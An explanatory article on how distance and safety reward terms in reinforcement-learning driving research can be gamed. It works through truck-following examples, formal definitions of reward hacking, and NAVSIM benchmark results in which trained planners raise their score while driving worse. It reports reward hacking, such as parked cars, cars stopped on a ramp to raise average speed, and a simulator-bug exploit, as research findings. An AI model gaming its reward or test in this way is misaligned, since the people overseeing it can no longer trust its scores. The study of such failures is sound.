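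### Convergence is a different guarantee

Papers on shaped rewards sometimes prove that training will converge, but this doesn't prove that the best policy is unchanged. Huang and colleagues prove two results about DriveVLM-RL. Its reward always lies between the collision penalty and 1, and under standard assumptions each update leaves the policy's expected return no lower than before, apart from an error that shrinks during training. They measure that return with the shaped reward, so the second result shows that training makes steady progress on that reward, not that the reward favours good driving.

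A reward of 1 for every step at a standstill is bounded and depends only on the state, and an algorithm can easily converge on it, but the policy it learns is to park. DriveVLM-RL gives its shaping reward directly, up to 1 at every step, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply to it. Huang and colleagues support their reward with driving tests, which are the right kind of evidence for it.

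### Shaping that fades out

A designer can also use a direct distance term early in training and then remove it. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a method that gradually lowers the weight of the shaping reward to zero. After that, only the original reward counts, so the best policies are the same as they would be without the distance term, whatever its form.

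The method grew out of a problem with converting any added reward into a potential that depends on the action as well as the state. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how later work showed that this conversion can change the best policy. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that a potential that depends only on the state shifts the values of all actions in that state equally, while one that also depends on the action can change their order. The program then has to correct for the potential whenever it chooses an action, a step that fading avoids.

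But fading removes the early warning just when violations have become rare. Suppose a car trained with a distance term has learned to stay 30 m behind the truck. Once the term is gone, each metre closer adds 0.05 in progress reward, and only the occasional penalty discourages a shorter gap. At 1 violation in 1,000 drives, detecting a change in risk takes tens of thousands of drives, and the policy may gradually shorten the gap in the meantime. Potential-based shaping, by contrast, can stay in place throughout training. Fading also needs care with algorithms that learn from stored drives, because the old rewards may still include the distance term after its weight has reached zero.

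### Is a margin a means or an end?

Both methods assume that the original reward is right and that distance only helps the algorithm learn. Knox treats distance this way in his talk, citing a 2020 reward by Wang and colleagues that adds 0.02 for each metre of lengthwise distance and 0.01 for each metre of sideways distance. If people want distance only because it prevents crashes, a reward that already counts crashes correctly doesn't need a distance term.

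However, a close pass can be dangerous even when the car hits nothing. Suppose a car passes cyclists at 0.4 m, and in 1 of 10,000 such passes the cyclist swerves and the car hits them. With a collision penalty of 60,000, the average penalty is 6 per pass. The designer could instead subtract 6 for every such pass and drop the penalty for those collisions. Although the new term is not potential-based, every policy would keep the same expected return, with far less noise. This only works if the estimated risk is right, and a designer who keeps both penalties counts the same harm twice.

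If the cyclists in the simulator never swerve, the penalty of 6 is the only part of the reward that represents the danger. Potential-based shaping could not replace it, because the car would lose potential as it approached a cyclist and regain it afterwards. In that case, the penalty belongs in the original reward.

Some margins also matter for reasons other than collision risk. A pass at 0.4 m can frighten a cyclist, and the cyclist's experience is an outcome of the drive, like the passenger's. Regulation 157 legally requires a minimum following distance, so keeping it is one of the manufacturer's goals. These reasons stop applying beyond some distance, though. Few people would care whether a car follows a truck at 60 m or 80 m if the risk were the same. It seems reasonable to include a margin in the original reward up to the distance where people stop caring, and to use anything beyond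 that only as shaping.

Knox recommends writing the original reward first and adding any shaping as a separate function. None of the eight closely studied driving papers that used shaping separated the two. Keeping them separate lets developers plot both returns during training and see whether the shaped return rises while the original falls. With potential-based shaping and no discount, developers can also use the plot to check their code, because the two curves should stay a constant distance apart (0.4 in the truck example). If they don't, the shaping is changing the objective.

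## How can a policy score well on distance and still drive badly?

Potential-based shaping rewards the car once for each metre of margin it gains. Most distance terms in driving research are direct, so they reward the car for the same metre again at every step. In the truck example, the repeated reward is enough to make parking on a motorway score higher than driving.

### The margin paid every second

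Suppose the car earns 0.02 per metre of margin every second on top of its progress reward, and can't go faster than the truck's 20 m/s. If it holds a 30 m gap, which is a 20 m margin, for 60 seconds, it earns 60 for progress and 0.02 × 20 × 60 = 24 for distance. If it slows to 18 m/s, the margin grows from 20 m to 140 m and averages 80 m, so it earns 0.02 × 80 × 60 = 96 for distance. Its progress reward falls by only 6, to 54, so its return rises from 84 to 150.

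For a drive of *T* seconds at *k* m/s below the truck's speed, with a weight of *w* per metre per second, the two effects are

$$\text{progress lost} = \frac{kT}{20}, \qquad \text{distance reward gained} = \frac{w\,k\,T^2}{2}$$

They are equal when

$$w = \frac{0.1}{T}$$

The break-even weight is about 0.0017 for a one-minute drive, 0.00017 for ten minutes and 0.00003 for an hour. The loss from dropping back grows with the length of the drive, but the gain grows with the square of the length, so any positive weight rewards dropping back if the drive is long enough. With the potential-based version that kept its final potential, the break-even weight was 0.05 for drives of any length.

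The break-even weight doesn't depend on how much the car slows down, because *k* cancels. Above that weight, driving slower always increases the reward, and a car that stops at once scores 744. Each metre the car gives up reduces its progress reward by 0.05 but then adds 0.02 per second for the rest of the drive, which increases the total only if more than 2.5 seconds remain. The best policy therefore parks for 57.5 seconds and drives for the last 2.5, scoring slightly more than a car that never moves.

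Discounting reduces this effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps per second, future rewards add up to about ten seconds' worth, so the break-even weight stays near 0.005 however long the drive is. A weight of 0.02 is still four times too high.

### Hanging back and stopping

The parked car is a constructed case, and a designer watching it would quickly see the problem and change the reward. A car that drives too slowly is harder to notice. In their survey of motion planning, Li and colleagues warn that combining shaping rewards with safety rewards may leave a policy persistently following other vehicles at low speed. They list a reward for more separation from other vehicles among the common kinds of shaping, but they state the warning in general terms and give no measured run. They describe slow following as a local optimum, where training gets stuck although a better policy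 exists. In the truck example, by contrast, hanging back earns the most reward, so better training would find that policy sooner rather than correct it.

In one measured case, a reward for safety led to slow driving. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, trained a planner called ZTRS without any human driving to imitate. ZTRS uses camera images to choose among 16,384 fixed four-second paths. Its reward is based on the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which combines safety, progress and comfort in one number. The team also trained it on parts of that score. All columns in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

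| Reward used in training | Progress | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Whole score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety terms only | 63.3 | 98.6 | 96.3 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 83.8 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 84.1 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 85.3 |

Without a reward for progress, the planner makes about a quarter less progress, and its collision score is only 0.2 points higher than when both safety and progress are rewarded. Its TTC score is the lowest of the three, even though its training rewarded TTC among other things, but that gap is small and may be chance. The drop in progress is far too large to be chance, since two full training runs with different random starts differed by only 0.2 points in overall score.

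The safety terms here also include staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and keeping to the lane, so the experiment doesn't isolate a distance term. It also doesn't reproduce the truck example, where the car parks because distance outweighs a progress reward that is present. It does show that a planner may give up a lot of progress and gain little safety. The clearest observed cases of a car standing still, the retrained Roach policies and the *DriveMind* baseline, came from other rewards.

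### Staying just inside a threshold

A threshold encourages the opposite behaviour, which is driving as close to the limit as possible. Driving right at the 10 m limit already earned the most under the progress reward, as long as the simulated truck never braked. A car that keeps a 10.1 m gap for the whole drive never violates the constraint, but it has almost no room for error.

The case is constructed, but it resembles the way Braoui and colleagues' car evaded the penalty for not braking near a red light.

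Thresholds also lose information about how the car behaves on either side of them. Suppose the minimum following distance is 10 m, and that following at 9.9 m leads to a crash in 2.6% of drives, at 10.1 m in 2.5% and at 30 m in 0.02%. One policy always follows at 10.1 m. Another follows at 30 m in half its drives and at 9.9 m in the rest, so it crashes in about 1.3% of drives, roughly half as often as the first. A pass-or-fail reward for the 10 m limit still gives the second policy only half the score of the first.

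### Using the assumptions in the measure

TTC assumes constant speed and direction, so a policy can satisfy it and still drive dangerously, as long as the danger arises only when speed or direction changes.

Take a penalty that applies whenever TTC is below 2 seconds. The car approaches the truck at 22 m/s, closing at 2 m/s, until the gap is 4 m and TTC is exactly 2 seconds. From there it slows gently so that its closing speed in m/s is always half the gap in metres:

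$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{d/2} = 2 \text{ s}, \qquad d(t) = 4e^{-t/2}$$

Four seconds later the gap is 0.54 m, the car is travelling at just over 20 m/s, and the penalty has never applied. The car needs to brake at no more than 1 m/s², so a comfort term wouldn't penalize it either.

The assumption about direction leaves a similar gap. A car that passes a cyclist at 20 m/s with 0.4 m to spare has an infinite TTC as long as both travel in parallel lines, because those lines never meet. But the cyclist could swerve. Both cases are invented examples. A measure in metres would detect the danger in them, but it would miss fast approaches from further away.

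A policy can find such behaviour without representing the formula. If tailgating brings a little more progress and the measure doesn't penalise it, ordinary trial and error will move the car closer to the one ahead.

### Moving the danger to something unscored

A distance term covers only certain objects and rules, so a car can increase its distance from those by moving towards something the term leaves out. The extra cases of cars leaving the road at junctions in *Balancing Progress and Safety* are a partial example, because the reward had a separate penalty for leaving the road but gave no graded warning as the car approached the edge.

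In the truck example, the unscored road user could be the driver behind. Suppose a second car follows 15 m behind the first, also at 20 m/s, and the first car brakes at 8 m/s² to increase its margin to the truck. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard. Only the first car slows during that second, so the second car is then 8 m/s faster and remains so until it hits the first, 2.4 seconds after the first began braking. The margin to the truck grew throughout, and a score that counts only at-fault collisions may not include the crash.

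The best-known observed case comes from traffic control. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from a ramp. Most of the cars followed a standard model of human driving, and a trained policy set the acceleration of the rest. The true objective was to keep average commuting time and accelerations low, but the proxy replaced commuting time with average speed.

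Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly, but larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. The motorway traffic then kept its speed, so the average speed of all vehicles rose, even though the passengers in the stopped cars never arrived. For example, suppose merging slows 20 motorway cars from 20 to 18 m/s, and the merging car also drives at 18 m/s. The mean speed is 18 m/s. If the merging car stops instead, the other 20 cars stay at 20 m/s and the mean is 400/21, or about 19 m/s.

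Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, and five of the rewards lowered the true reward. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly once the policy network passed a certain size. One of those four measured speed only near the merge, so it left out traffic elsewhere. The drops occurred even though the proxy and the true reward correlated strongly in most of the settings. The team didn't use a distance term, and their policies were small by today's standards, but the result is a reason to distrust a reward that has worked only with a weaker policy.

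### Exploiting the simulator

A policy with a reasonable reward can also drive badly if the simulator allows something a real car can't do. Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to overtake race cars, then ran it on a car one tenth of full size. Their simulator advances in discrete steps, and the steering can jump from fully left to fully right between two steps. A real steering system takes time to do that. According to the paper, policies that use such jumps make the physical car weave from side to side.

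The main reward grows with the square of the throttle, up to 5 per step, and doesn't depend on distance. A step with a full steering reversal earns −2 instead. Sivashangaran and colleagues don't report a run without this penalty, so the paper doesn't show how much difference it made. As printed, the penalty applies only when the product of the last two steering commands, on a scale from −1 to 1, is exactly −1. A swing from 99% left to 99% right would avoid it, so a rule meant to prevent one kind of gaming allows another. Nothing in the paper suggests that the trained car learned to do this.

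Pan and colleagues rewarded policies in an Atari game for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some policies used a simulator bug to freeze the plane at the start of the level while the game's clock kept running.

A policy can exploit simulated traffic in ways that are specific to distance terms. The human-driver model in the motorway experiment slows down whenever it gets too close to the car in front. In another hypothetical case, every simulated driver does this reliably, so a car can cut in with 2 m to spare and let the driver behind restore the margin. Distracted drivers on real roads would sometimes fail to slow down.

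### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the ways a proxy can fail into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These categories suggest different reasons for the same bad score.

*Regressional* failure can happen with any imperfect proxy, because selecting the highest score also favors errors that raise the score. Suppose a planner compares 100 paths past a cyclist, all with a true clearance of 1 m, and measures each with a typical error of 0.2 m. The path it picks will appear to have about 1.5 m of clearance. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this is the easiest variant to address, since someone who knows the size of the error can correct for it.

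*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the highest scores go with worse outcomes when very large errors in the score are more common than very large values of the goal. In driving, this might happen if a lorry hides a cyclist from the car's sensors in some positions, and the measured clearance jumps to the next visible object, 50 m away. The car would then get its best distance score in the positions where it can't see the cyclist.

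*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation pushes the system outside the range where the proxy and the goal were related. A gap of 30 m is safer than one of 12 m, but adding 20 m to a 600 m gap makes no difference to safety. *Embedded Agency* calls this harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour can change sharply outside the usual range.

*Causal* failure, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained on a learned score may write longer answers that are no better. Among human drivers, a long TTC probably correlates with safety partly because attentive drivers tend to keep a long TTC and also drive safely. A policy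 can reduce its closing speed just enough to keep TTC at 2 seconds without being attentive.

*Adversarial* failure involves someone, or something, that deliberately games the proxy. The table gives the closest match for each kind of driving failure.

| Behaviour | Example | Observed or constructed | Closest variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging back or stopping | Parking to collect margin from the truck | Constructed for a distance term; slow and parked cars observed under other rewards | Extremal |
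| Staying just inside a threshold | Holding 10.1 m | Constructed; a related case observed at red lights | Regressional |
| Using the measure's assumptions | Closing in while TTC stays at 2 s | Constructed | Causal |
| Moving the danger | Stopping cars on the ramp to raise average speed | Observed in simulation, without a distance term | Causal |
| Exploiting the simulator | Jumping from full left to full right steering | Reported for simulator-trained racing policies, without a distance term | Extremal |

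Some of these matches are debatable. The ramp is a causal case because congestion affects both average speed and commuting time, but it is also extremal because ordinary traffic control never holds a car on a ramp for good. None of the trained policies clearly fits the adversarial category, because they followed whatever raised the reward and there is no sign that any of them modelled how the designers measured it. A developer who tunes a system to a public driving score is a better fit.

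### When does a proxy count as hackable?

Skalse and colleagues give an exact definition. Let *J*₁ and *J*₂ be the expected returns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ in the set under consideration for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Under this definition, the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. The truck example meets it easily when the margin is added to the reward every second. The proxy gives 84 for keeping up and 150 for slowing to 18 m/s, while progress alone gives 60 for keeping up and 54 for slowing.

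The two policies around the 10 m threshold also meet this condition. They follow the pattern of an example in the paper, where the true reward is a smooth hump and the proxy is a step. The proxy gives a higher score to staying at one position on the step than to moving left or right at random, while the true reward gives it a lower one.

Random choices also explain why almost every proxy meets the definition of hackable. A policy's return is the sum of each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, so a policy that mixes two behaviours gets a return between theirs. The result still holds when we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy. However, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable pair of reward functions exists for any finite set of policies.

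A definition this strict counts disagreements that nobody would worry about, such as how to rank two policies that both crash constantly. *Correlated Proxies* instead requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward over the behavior of an ordinary *base policy*. Reward hacking then occurs if a policy trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In one of its driving cases, the paper uses typical human driving as the base. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

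In the truck example, suppose the driver who holds 30 m is the base, and the true reward is progress minus 1,000 for a crash. With the crash rates above, and crashes halfway through the drive on average, the base driver gets 59.8. The car at 10.1 m gets about 34, and the car at 18 m/s can't get more than 54. Both cars would count as reward hacking, the first because it crashes more often and the second because it makes less progress. But this comparison needs a true reward that includes crashes, and designers use a proxy because they don't have one.

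### A geometric account

Skalse's definition concerns whether a harmful change of policy exists. Karwowski and colleagues tried to explain why training should be expected to lead to such a change, and why the true reward often rises before it falls.

A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. This list makes each policy a point in a high-dimensional space, and the achievable points form a solid with flat faces. The return is a linear function on that solid, so each reward corresponds to a direction, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

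Training on the proxy starts somewhere inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, the true return rises too. Each time the path reaches a face, it can't continue straight ahead, so it turns to follow the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that new direction may lower the true return.

In the truck example two dimensions are enough, mean speed and mean margin, since the rewards depend on nothing else. Let *p* be the mean speed as a share of 20 m/s. A car that drives first and stops later has a smaller mean margin than one that stops first, even if both cover the same distance. In a 60-second drive, the mean margin in metres can be anything in the range

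$$20 + 600(1-p)^2 \;\le\; \bar m \;\le\; 20 + 600(1-p^2)$$

Suppose people value extra margin slightly, at 0.0005 per metre per second. That is below the break-even weight, so keeping up with the truck is best by their values. The proxy still weights margin at 0.02. Training starts with a half-trained car driving at a steady 10 m/s and follows the steepest path, with both dimensions scaled from 0 to 1.

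| Policy | Mean speed | Mean margin | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 m/s | 320 m | 414 | 39.6 |
| Where the path meets the boundary | 10.4 m/s | 458 m | 581 | 44.9 |
| End of training | 0.8 m/s | 619 m | 745 | 21.1 |
| Keeping up with the truck | 20 m/s | 20 m | 84 | 60.6 |

At first the car can raise both its speed and its margin by doing more of its slow driving early on. Once it can't do any more of this, it can increase its margin only by giving up speed. The proxy then keeps rising while the true return falls by more than half.

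Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments on grids of up to 14 by 14 and random networks of up to 512 states. They collected 30,400 data points and computed the policies directly instead of training neural networks. True reward was more likely to drop when the proxy was further from it. The drop was less severe for shortsighted agents, which agrees with the effect of discounting behind the truck. But a short horizon can be a problem in driving if the car has to brake for something ten seconds away.

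### Stopping early

The account also leads to a rule for stopping. If the angle between the proxy *R*₁ and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop as soon as

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1 \rVert$$

Here η is the occupancy measure, and the size of *R*₁ includes only the part of the reward that can affect the ranking of policies. The left side is the gain in the proxy per unit of change in behaviour. This gain is highest while the path runs straight and falls when the path starts sliding along a face. In the truck example the two rewards are about 69° apart, and the rule stops training exactly at the boundary. The car keeps its true return of 44.9 instead of falling to 21.1, but it never gets near the return of 60.6 for keeping up.

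That loss is typical. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. It gives up reward because it stops early enough to prevent a drop under every true reward within the angle, including many that would have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the angle was small. If the designer's estimate of the angle is too low, the rule no longer guarantees that a drop will be prevented, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping.

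Nobody knows the angle for a driving policy, and there are far too many states and actions to list. Developers could estimate the occupancy measure from simulated drives, but Karwowski and colleagues note that this would be expensive and noisy. Giving up 10% of the reward might be acceptable to prevent a dangerous policy, but a car that gives up 44% may not have learned to drive.

### Is the proxy imprecise or does it break down?

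One objection to the geometric account is that it treats the proxy as an approximation of the true reward, while the serious failures come from proxies that stop approximating it once behaviour leaves familiar conditions. If a proxy's return is within ε of the true return for every policy, the best policy under the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the true best, so optimising the proxy is safe within that limit. In the story of a bounty on dead snakes, the number of dead snakes was a good measure of progress in reducing the snake population until people began breeding snakes for the bounty, after which it didn't measure progress at all.

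The uncapped margin is consistent with the objection. At an ordinary following margin of 20 m, the distance reward is only 0.4 per second. With a truck 1,200 m ahead, it is about 24 per second, while the progress reward is at most 1 per second. If the designer kept the same wrong weight but stopped counting margin above 30 m, the distance reward could never exceed 36 per drive. Even if people placed no value on the margin, the loss in true return could not exceed 36. The actual loss would be only 0.5, because the car would drop back by 10 m once and then keep up.

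The closing car with a TTC of 2 seconds, the hidden cyclist and the steering jumps also seem to be examples of a proxy failing. In each, the score is informative when a person is driving but nearly useless when the policy is.

Pan and colleagues' nine rewards offer a rough test of the two views. Four contain the right quantities with the wrong weights, the kind of error an approximation makes. Only one of these four, which penalized lane changes too little, lowered the true reward as the networks grew, though another, in the Atari game, lowered it when training went on longer. The other five use a different quantity or measure only part of the area, and four of those lowered the true reward as the networks grew. Nine cases chosen by hand are too few to settle the matter.

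The 10 m threshold is harder to explain as a breakdown, because people do follow trucks at 10 m and the conditions are familiar. The reward is too coarse to separate a bad gap from a good one. The lane-change penalty is similar. Wrong weights and coarse thresholds can cause harm on an ordinary road, even when the policy does nothing strange.

The two views are also closer than they seem, because the angle gives states that ordinary drivers never reach the same weight as any others. Two rewards that agree on every normal drive can therefore be far apart by this measure, and the geometric view then predicts the failure too. But a designer who has only looked at normal drives will think the angle is small, set θ too low and stop training too late. To estimate the angle properly, they would have to judge situations such as a car parked 1,200 m behind a truck before any policy has produced them.

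## What happened when driving scores became training targets?

The best evidence on what happens when training optimises a real driving score comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. Researchers first used its score to compare planners, then began training planners to raise it. *LaWanle* (2026) names planners that learn to reproduce rule-based scores for candidate paths, such as Hydra-MDP and DrivoR, and others that receive such scores as rewards, such as AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1. Some teams have released versions of a planner from before and after this kind of training, so outsiders can check what else changed when the score went up.

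### How NAVSIM scores a plan

In each scene, the planner receives recorded sensor data and outputs one plan for the next four seconds. A simulated car follows the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. This test is *open-loop* because the planner gets no feedback from its own driving. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner observes the new situation after the car moves, then plans again.

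The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) multiplies two gates by a weighted mean:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 for other collisions that are its fault. DAC is 1 if the car stays in the drivable area and 0 if it leaves. EP measures progress relative to a rule-based reference planner, on a scale from 0 to 1. TTC (time to collision) and C (comfort) are each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

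Under PDMS, a plan that passes every check and makes 80% of the reference progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. The same plan would score 0.5 if it failed only the TTC check. A car that stands still on an open road and passes every check scores 7/12, or 0.58, while a car that causes a crash scores at most 0.5 and usually 0. PDMS therefore ranks standing still above crashing, unlike most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues tested.

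Time-to-collision (TTC) is the only part of PDMS that reflects how close the car is to hitting other traffic before a collision happens, but it is scored only as pass or fail against a threshold. A car that tailgates at a steady speed can still get full marks because the gap isn't closing.

The extended version, EPDMS, has more gates and more terms:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

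DDC covers driving direction and drops to 0.5 if the car travels 2 m or more against traffic within one second, and to 0 at 6 m or more. TLC covers traffic lights. LK, for lane keeping, fails if the car is more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for two seconds outside intersections. HC checks comfort over the recorded past and the plan together, and EC checks whether two successive plans produce similar motion.

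EPDMS also has a filter that removes the penalty for a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too. Published EPDMS values may not be comparable because this filter was corrected, and *GraphWorld* (2026) separates values computed before and after the correction.

### What else changed when the score rose

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated released planners without retraining them. For most of them, it compared a version trained by imitation with one further trained by reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD used PDMS as the reward. Qwen-Drive used similar terms with weights of 6, 4 and 2, plus a reward for staying close to the human driver's path. The table gives results on NAVSIM's standard test set of 12,146 scenes.

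| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Direction | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive, version 1 to 2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
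| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Heading jitter adds up how much the plan's turning changes from one half-second to the next. A straight line or a steady curve has none, and a weaving path has a lot. After training, the smaller ReCogDrive model plans paths with more than three times as much jitter, and its lane-keeping failure rate rises from 14% to about 20%. PDMS doesn't include lane keeping, direction or the smoothness of the planned path.

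Rescoring the same plans with EPDMS, which includes lane keeping and driving direction, shrinks the improvement. ReCogDrive-2B gains 0.019 instead of 0.042, and DiffusionDrive gains only 0.003, too little to distinguish from zero.

NoRD improved on all four measures, so training on PDMS doesn't have to make unscored behaviour worse. It started from a much lower score than the other four planners, and even after training it scored below where they started. It had more obvious faults to fix, and fixing them may have improved both its score and its driving. The share of its plans that passed both gates rose from 82% to 92%, while progress among the plans that passed hardly changed. NoRD also picks its plans from a fixed set of human paths, which might limit how strange they can get, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

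These comparisons cover one released model at each stage, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The two DiffusionDrive versions are also separate releases, so they may differ in other ways besides the use of reinforcement learning.

### Driving the wrong way for the same score

To check how little driving direction affects PDMS, Zhu and colleagues built pairs of plans by hand. One plan in each pair follows the route, and the other is the same plan shifted sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m into an oncoming lane. They kept only pairs in which both plans avoided collisions, stayed in the drivable area, had the same TTC and comfort results, and differed by less than 0.1 m in progress. That left 42 pairs from 37 scenes. The shifted plans travel 8.80 m against traffic on average, yet the mean difference in PDMS between paired plans is 0.000019.

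The wrong-way plans would have scored 0.278 lower if direction had been included in the weighted mean with a weight of 5, and 0.797 lower if it had been a gate, as in EPDMS. So a designer who adds the missing direction term also has to decide whether good progress can make up for driving on the wrong side of the road.

The pairs show that the score permits wrong-way driving, but not that optimisation leads to it. TOAD, which searches for better paths while the car is driving, gives more direct evidence because the planner's network stays fixed. It repeatedly samples paths, keeps those with the highest predicted PDMS and samples new ones near them. On 450 difficult scenes, one round raised the true PDMS of the top-rated path by 0.008, but lowered its direction score from 0.94 to 0.91 and its EPDMS from 0.809 to 0.795.

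TOAD's search penalizes discomfort and straying from the original plan, so it doesn't always drive the top-rated path. After ten rounds, the path it would drive has a direction score of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the top-rated one. In a version whose target includes direction, the search slightly raised direction compliance on recorded scenes, from 0.9933 to 0.9944. The two versions also differ in their networks and other weights, so the added direction term may not be the only reason for their different results.

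### Would a graded comfort score have helped?

Planners almost never fail NAVSIM's comfort check. Across 291,504 combinations of planner and scene, Zhu and colleagues found 410 failures, or 0.14%. The check sets limits on six quantities, including acceleration, jerk and how fast the car turns. One of the six limits can't be exceeded because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always zero. Because failures are so rare, a planner can learn almost nothing from the comfort term during training.

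A threshold can also hide a decline. Plan-R1, another planner refined by reinforcement learning, improved its overall score in nuPlan, and its planned paths became less jittery. But its average peak forward jerk rose from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³ when the traffic replayed its recorded movements, and from 0.85 to 1.05 m/s³ when the traffic reacted to the car. The comfort pass rate stayed above 98% throughout.

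A graded comfort term seems the obvious remedy, and Zhu and colleagues tried three. Let *r<sub>k</sub>* be the share of each limit that the motion uses up, so that 1 means it has reached the limit. The strictest version scores the worst of them:

$$C_{\text{worst}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \max_k r_k\right)$$

This is a distance to violation, measured as a fraction of the limit. The second version averages the margins over all the limits, and the third passes the worst margin through a smooth curve whose output stays close to pass or fail. Each of the three versions replaced the comfort check in a rescoring of finished plans from both versions of DiffusionDrive.

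All three still scored the optimised version higher, despite its jittery plans. On the 450 difficult scenes, it kept 65% of its PDMS lead under the strictest score, 83% under the average and 97% under the smooth curve. On a second set, built from scenes in which another planner had failed, it kept 75%, 87% and 98%.

The grading made so little difference because NAVSIM scores the simulated car's motion, not the planned motion. A controller called a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) steers and accelerates the car to follow the plan, and it smooths out much of the plan's roughness. In ReCogDrive-2B, the average peak acceleration in the plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² after training, but in the simulated motion it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Even a graded score that detects small differences in the simulated motion can't detect those the controller has removed.

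The test is limited evidence against graded rewards. Nobody retrained a planner with graded comfort, and doing so might have produced different plans. Comfort also has a weight of only 2 in 12, so a complete failure lowers PDMS by at most 0.17. Zhu and colleagues graded comfort but not TTC, so the result doesn't show what a graded margin to other traffic would have done.

### Gains that depend on the controller

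Passengers feel the car's motion, so jitter in the planned path may do no harm if the controller always smooths it out. Zhu and colleagues accept this, so they tested what happens when the controller changes.

The closed-loop tests covered 288 four-second scenes, with a new plan every half-second and traffic that replayed its recorded movements. In one condition, the LQR controller drove the car. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car to exactly where the plan put it half a second later. The first plan in each scene was the same in both conditions. The table gives PDMS before and after optimisation, with the change calculated from unrounded scores.

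| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 (+0.218) | 0.688 → 0.452 (−0.236) |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 (+0.158) | 0.690 → 0.490 (−0.200) |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 (+0.136) | 0.787 → 0.398 (−0.388) |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 (+0.186) | 0.516 → 0.672 (+0.156) |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 (+0.073) | 0.761 → 0.854 (+0.093) |

For three of the five planners, training improved results with the controller but worsened them with playback. With the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road in 66 scenes before training and 27 after, but with playback, the count rose from 26 to 111. Training added less jitter to Qwen-Drive's plans than to the other two planners' plans, so jitter alone can't explain the reversal.

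Repeated replanning seems to matter more than any single plan. When the team kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed the optimised version's score by only 0.005. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the optimised version's plans slowed the car during the second half-second, but the car never got that far because a new plan with a higher speed replaced the old one after the first half-second. In 196 of 287 scenes, all seven replacement plans set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment, compared with one scene for the imitation version. In one example, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

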